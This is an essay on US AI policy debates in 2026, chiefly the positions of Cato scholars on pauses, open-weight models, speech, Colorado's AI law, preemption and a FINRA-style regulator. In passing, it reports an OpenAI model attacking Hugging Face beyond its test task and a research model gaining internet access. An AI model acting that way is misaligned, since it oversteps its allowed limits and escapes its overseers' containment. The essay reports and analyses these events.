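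He found the OpenAI case more serious. The model had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a more complex way than the testers had intended. Londoño wrote that companies should take loss of control seriously and respond by building better test environments. He argued that a pause would hold back cybersecurity defenders until attackers caught up, and would delay medical advances. Sanders had also cited viruses that Stanford researchers made with AI's help, and Londoño replied that these kill drug-resistant bacteria.

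Human error is not a very reassuring explanation, because people will keep making mistakes when they set up tests, and the same mistake does more damage when the model is better at hacking. The incidents also fit Huddleston's test poorly, because computer crime law is written for people who break into systems on purpose, and no person at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. Where there is no bad actor behind the harm and existing law does not clearly apply, her reasoning leads to a narrow new rule, perhaps on how developers contain models during tests.

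It was also hard to say in September that anyone had found the solutions. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had just written that no lab had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Six days after Huddleston's post, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

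Londoño could fairly say that he had asked for improvements like these. But OpenAI had stopped work on its strongest models for eleven days, which suggests that a short pause is compatible with better containment. This pause was far smaller than the one Sanders wanted, so we can't infer much from it about the downsides of a long one.

In November the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Faster progress is not itself a catastrophe, but if progress has doubled in speed, Huddleston's approach leaves courts less time to apply old laws to new cases and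 the public less time to learn from early harms.

Some of the pressure for government action came from AI company employees. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter about slowing AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" development, Fortune (2026) reported, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Companies could slow down voluntarily, which would suit Cato's preference for soft law, but a company that did so alone would mostly hand the lead to a rival. Axios (2026) describes this problem in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

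Voluntary monitoring has a similar weakness. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's November report partly supports Karpf's argument. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help others accelerate too.

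### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and they contain much of what the model has learned. Most American labs keep their best models' weights on private servers. Developers of open-weight models post the weights publicly, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the models, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Huddleston calls such models "open source," but the stricter definition of that term also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed 16 notable releases, and none met the stricter definition.

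In her post of 17 November 2026, Huddleston argued that policies that stop competitive open models from developing in the United States would harm the American industry's global position. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds an economic argument. It points out that anyone can build software around an open model to suit it to a particular job, while the owner of a closed model will build only a few such products. Open models also make it harder for a handful of companies to control the technology, which should appeal to libertarians.

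The security objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic screens questions to its own models for signs of hacking or weapons research and can close a user's account. A downloaded model has no such filter, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe model to comply with harmful requests, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. The warning could be right even though Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones.

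The danger is probably greater for hacking than for biological weapons. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that a would-be bioterrorist also needs laboratory skill, materials and equipment, which a model cannot supply. A hacker needs little more than a computer. This is a problem for Cato's team, because Londoño opposed a pause, arguing that defenders must keep better models than attackers have. Mozilla put the lag between open and closed models at about four months, so if companies keep releasing open models, the defenders' lead lasts roughly that long.

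Three days after Huddleston's post, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. They cited Airbnb and DoorDash among their examples and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models, so they agreed with the main point of Huddleston's post.

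The chairs' proposal is fairly narrow by Huddleston's standards, since it would restrict particular uses and leave most private companies free to choose. It deals with American dependence on Chinese suppliers but does much less about misuse, because hackers could still download GLM-5.3.

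## Free speech, security and federal law: the specialists' arguments

David Inserra opposes much of the same regulation as Huddleston, but his main concern is its effect on speech. His July 2024 Briefing Paper cited a figure that about a third of generative AI users used it to learn about something. He thought the rules on what chatbots may say could eventually matter more than the long fight over what people may post on social media.

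### Barriers to entry and pressure on content

Inserra thinks regulation reduces speech in two ways. Rules that are expensive to follow keep new companies out of the market, so nobody builds more permissive chatbots, and users have to rely on the large companies' chatbots, which refuse a good deal of lawful speech. Governments can also target content directly by pressing developers to suppress misinformation and hate speech or to align their models with particular values.

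Inserra's evidence on barriers to entry comes from Europe. The European Union had only 3 of the world's 50 largest technology companies and one of the 49 private startups worth more than $10 billion. These figures don't measure how much technology rules contributed to the shortage. Inserra also blames general business regulation, and the EU's AI Act was too new to have had much effect. A leading model costs so much to build that most newcomers would stay out even without rules.

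Inserra worries most about informal government pressure on AI content, because an American law against particular viewpoints could be unconstitutional. Google's research on its Gemini chatbot cited both Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British AI safety summit in 2023. Gemini refused almost every request for a picture of a white person, even in historical scenes. But Inserra attributes this failure to Google's own choices, and no law required it, so the case is weak evidence that governments were responsible. European law may have a stronger influence, because a company that wants to sell in Europe may build one model to suit European rules and offer it to Americans too.

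Inserra objects to limits on chatbots expressing lawful opinions and arguments, but he accepts limits on malware and bioweapon instructions.

### How easily users can switch

Inserra expects competition to make restrictive policies shorter-lived at AI companies than at social networks. A social network is more useful when more people are on it, so anyone who leaves gives up an audience. A chatbot user has no audience to lose and can open an account with another company in minutes.

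Inserra is right about the audience, but he gives no figures for how many users switch, and they may have other reasons to stay. He predicts that people will soon have personalized AI tools that fit their values. A chatbot that has learned someone's habits over several years is harder to leave than a new one, unless the user can take that history along.

Many people get a chatbot as part of another service rather than choosing one separately. *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2026) gives Google's AI summaries and Grok's fact checks as examples of how people now get information. The summaries come with a search engine, and the fact checks come with the social network X. A user who wants to avoid Grok's fact checks may therefore have to give up an audience on X.

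Users also have to notice that something is missing. A refused request for a picture is obvious, but someone who asks for a summary of a debate may never find out that the chatbot left out an argument. Switching also helps only if the alternatives differ. The Future of Free Speech, whose survey Inserra relies on, found that the main AI companies seemed to have chosen a "sanitized model" from the start. The example of Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, suggests that a newcomer can take a different approach, but few newcomers have as much money as Musk.

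Inserra's soft-law remedies also depend on users switching. He wants companies, government and outside groups to develop best practices and voluntary codes together. He concedes that this can produce restrictive norms, especially under government pressure, and that content moderation may be an example, but he argues that competition can correct such mistakes. If users rarely switch, though, a voluntary code adopted by every large company could restrict speech about as much as a law would, and users could not challenge it under the First Amendment.

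### Colorado's law and the xAI suit

In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Its sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, said many algorithms "have biases baked in" that affect who gets a home or a job (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Rodriguez's Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Consumer Reports (2025) supported the law, citing a survey of more than 2,000 adults in which large majorities wanted an explanation and a right to correct errors when AI drives a hiring decision.

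Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, loan, housing, insurance, health care or similar needs. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination.

Suppose a Denver landlord rejects a tenant because of a software score. The landlord would have had to tell her beforehand that AI was involved. After the rejection, she would have been entitled to learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal. Inserra correctly replies that existing law already punishes discrimination, but a tenant who does not know that software scored her is unlikely to use that law.

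xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It complained that developers would have to embed "the state's preferred views" in their systems, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company also argued that the law was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated equal protection.

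Inserra supported the speech claim by comparing a developer who selects training data and decides how a model should treat it to a newspaper's editorial board. The Supreme Court protected similar choices by social media platforms in 2024, in cases brought by NetChoice. He also argued that Colorado's law favored one viewpoint because it exempted discrimination meant "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." In *Chiles* (2026), the Court had just ruled 8–1 that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, as applied to a Christian counselor, was unlawful because it favored one viewpoint.

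The text of the law weakens his argument. The diversity exemption covers only "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool," words that Inserra leaves out of his quotation. It would have covered an employer that used AI to advertise a job to more women, but not one that used AI to choose between applicants.

Inserra also warns that Google's summaries, Grok's fact checks and every similar tool would face legal risks over answers that Colorado dislikes. Most of those answers have nothing to do with a decision about someone's loan or job, so the law would not have covered them. It would have applied if an employer had asked Grok to rank applicants. Because xAI sells a general-purpose technology, it had some reason to fear that it would have to adjust the whole model for such uses.

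One clause supports Inserra's suspicion that legislators wanted to influence what chatbots say. It exempts chatbots that answer questions under a use policy forbidding "discriminatory or harmful" content, which ties an exemption to a restriction on speech. The clause seems to add little, though, because the law already excluded chatbots that play no part in consequential decisions.

No court ruled on any of this before Colorado changed the law. The Justice Department joined xAI's side on 24 April, and three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both parties. Legislators then passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

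The rejected tenant still gets much of the help. According to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, she can ask for more information about the decision, correct wrong data and request a human review. This partly meets Inserra's objection, because companies mainly have to explain their decisions and have less reason to change their models' outputs.

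Supporters of the first law were less happy. Westword reported that Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue.

xAI's suit was still going in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The company has also challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. A judge refused to suspend that ban in September, but mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The refusal therefore says little about how courts will treat AI output as speech.

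### State laws and federal preemption

Inserra also criticized Texas's AI law and warned that conservative states could demand the opposite of what Colorado wanted. A developer might then be unable to satisfy both states with one model. This is the strongest kind of complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because the company cannot solve the problem by following the stricter law. Inserra had already called for federal preemption in 2024.

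Matthew Mittelsteadt, Cato's first AI specialist, argued in June 2025 that a patchwork of state laws is itself a safety risk. A company has a limited number of people who understand both its models and the law. If several states require different tests, or define the same danger differently, those people may spend their time on paperwork instead of looking for flaws. Small companies would probably suffer most. But this depends on the laws being different enough to multiply the work, since a company can write one safety report for two states with similar requirements. If only one state requires a report, its law may be the company's only reason to write one.

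Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Kevin Frazier, who had not yet joined Cato, supported a moratorium in an article described on his Texas Law faculty profile. He compared it to the founders' decision to centralize economic regulation. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ten-year proposal, according to EPIC, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

The Trump administration tried to discourage state laws in other ways. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Mittelsteadt assessed for Cato that month, proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but left states free to pass laws that were not unduly restrictive. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and called for federal testing of powerful models for security risks, both consistent with what Cato's team has wanted.

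The plan also told agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias," which is harder to reconcile with Inserra's work. A government can be selective about what it buys, but officials have to decide what counts as bias, and a company that wants federal contracts will take their decision into account. That influence resembles the informal pressure Inserra disliked under Biden.

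An executive order later that year went further, calling for a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflicted with federal policy. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's AI law was the only state AI law the order named. Lawsuits are a slow way to remove a patchwork of state laws, since each suit deals with a single law, which the state can rewrite before a court rules.

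Both sides can cite Colorado's experience. Companies spent two years preparing for a law that never took effect, which is a drawback of letting states experiment. But the state corrected the law before it applied to anyone, and businesses in the other 49 states could watch. A mistake in a preemptive federal law would affect the whole country and might take longer to fix.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas says he proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June. By July the Trump administration was also considering such a body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog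 to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

The appeal of a FINRA-style body for AI is that experts could update safety tests about as fast as companies release models, while a federal agency kept the final word. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) calls the risks from advanced models "very much real" and thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them. He concedes more than Huddleston's preference for existing law would suggest.

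His doubts are constitutional. Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power and leave it unsupervised, though courts have accepted private help with regulation when public officials keep ultimate authority. A broker expelled from FINRA can hardly stay in business, and an AI company that lost its certification might be unable to release a model it had spent billions on. The more power the private body has, the more government supervision it needs, but supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

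Frazier thinks this has already happened in finance. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. More recently, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case.

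The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) separately objects that FINRA's officers were not appointed through a process involving Congress, which the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for people with real executive power. Closer supervision by the SEC might not fix this.

Frazier would split the job among several private bodies, each answering to a different federal agency. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing center, would decide which models are powerful enough to need testing and set minimum standards. The private bodies could write tests and carry out audits. Either only a federal agency could block a release or impose a penalty, or a private body could decide to do so, but its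 decision would take effect only after the agency had reviewed it.

This deals with much of the problem of private coercion, but it works less well for a general-purpose technology. A specialized medical model might face one evaluator, but a leading model can write malware and answer questions about biological viruses, so its developer would face several. Frazier also lists loss of control among the risks but does not say which agency would handle it. When OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in July, a cybersecurity body could have examined the hacking, but it is less clear who would have examined why the model went beyond its task.

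Industry influence is another difficulty. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI version might start with only a handful, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot*. A few companies could dominate such a body, especially if it depended on them for experts. Frazier hopes that published measures of evaluators' performance and competition between them would help. He admits that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so he wants CAISI's minimum standards.

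Critics who want more regulation partly agree. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Frazier would also leave coercion to the government, but he wants private bodies to have a much larger role.

In September Frazier described a more limited purpose for new governance. According to the summary of his post on Cato's website, it should address clear market failures that affect AI adoption and research, or regulatory uncertainty that holds up important development. Both are obstacles to AI's progress, whereas the August article had started from AI's dangers. A body designed to remove obstacles might look quite different from one designed to catch a dangerous model.

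### Limits on government power over AI companies

Juan Londoño wants the government to test models without licensing them. In May, after the release of models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, some Trump officials said the White House should regulate AI "like an FDA drug." Londoño replied in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that CAISI already had voluntary agreements with most leading companies to test models before release. He thought these tests could warn the government about risks without rigid rules.

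When reports suggested that the White House would not publish its AI testing framework, Londoño objected that a secret, voluntary scheme would reassure nobody, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño: Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone* (2026). It is fair to expect openness, but publishing the framework would not require a company to take part or to delay a model that failed.

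By October, Londoño was more worried about the government itself. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warns that officials' power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this puts protected speech at risk. Events in June help explain his concern. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6.

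Londoño's warning applies Feeney's distrust of police power to economic regulation. It also shows a weakness in informal arrangements, because a company that depends on officials' goodwill may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. A law that defined when officials could stop a release, and let companies appeal, might protect companies better than an arrangement with no written limits. Londoño does want a federal law, if it is the right one.

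### The federal bills

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework for the most advanced AI models in the fall of 2026. At an earlier hearing, she had said that federal agencies must lead the testing of such models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing of Frontier AI Models*). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, Londoño (2026) thinks a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute" that overrides state laws. He considers a patchwork of state laws costly, confusing and self-defeating.

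The three main proposals in Congress in early December do not meet that condition. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so companies would have to follow those as well as the federal rules.

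Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is probably the easiest of the three to reconcile with soft law, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the precautionary approach Inserra opposed in 2024. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, which could cover a case like the attack on Hugging Face.

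Preemption makes more sense for some state laws than for others. A leading model is the same product in every state, and only a few companies build one, so a single national safety test would save effort without leaving many people unprotected. Hiring and housing are different, because states already have their own discrimination laws and local businesses already follow them. Congress could override state rules on testing advanced models and leave laws like Colorado's alone. But if it replaced state rules with voluntary testing, companies might have no binding safety rules.

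After the midterm elections, Londoño saw an opening for a light-touch law. According to the summary of his November post, members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation, but any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that preferred a light touch. In May, however, he had complained that the administration was abandoning that approach, and in June it restricted Anthropic's models, so it may be less likely to veto heavy-handed regulation than he hopes. If Congress and the president cannot agree, companies will still face a patchwork of state laws.
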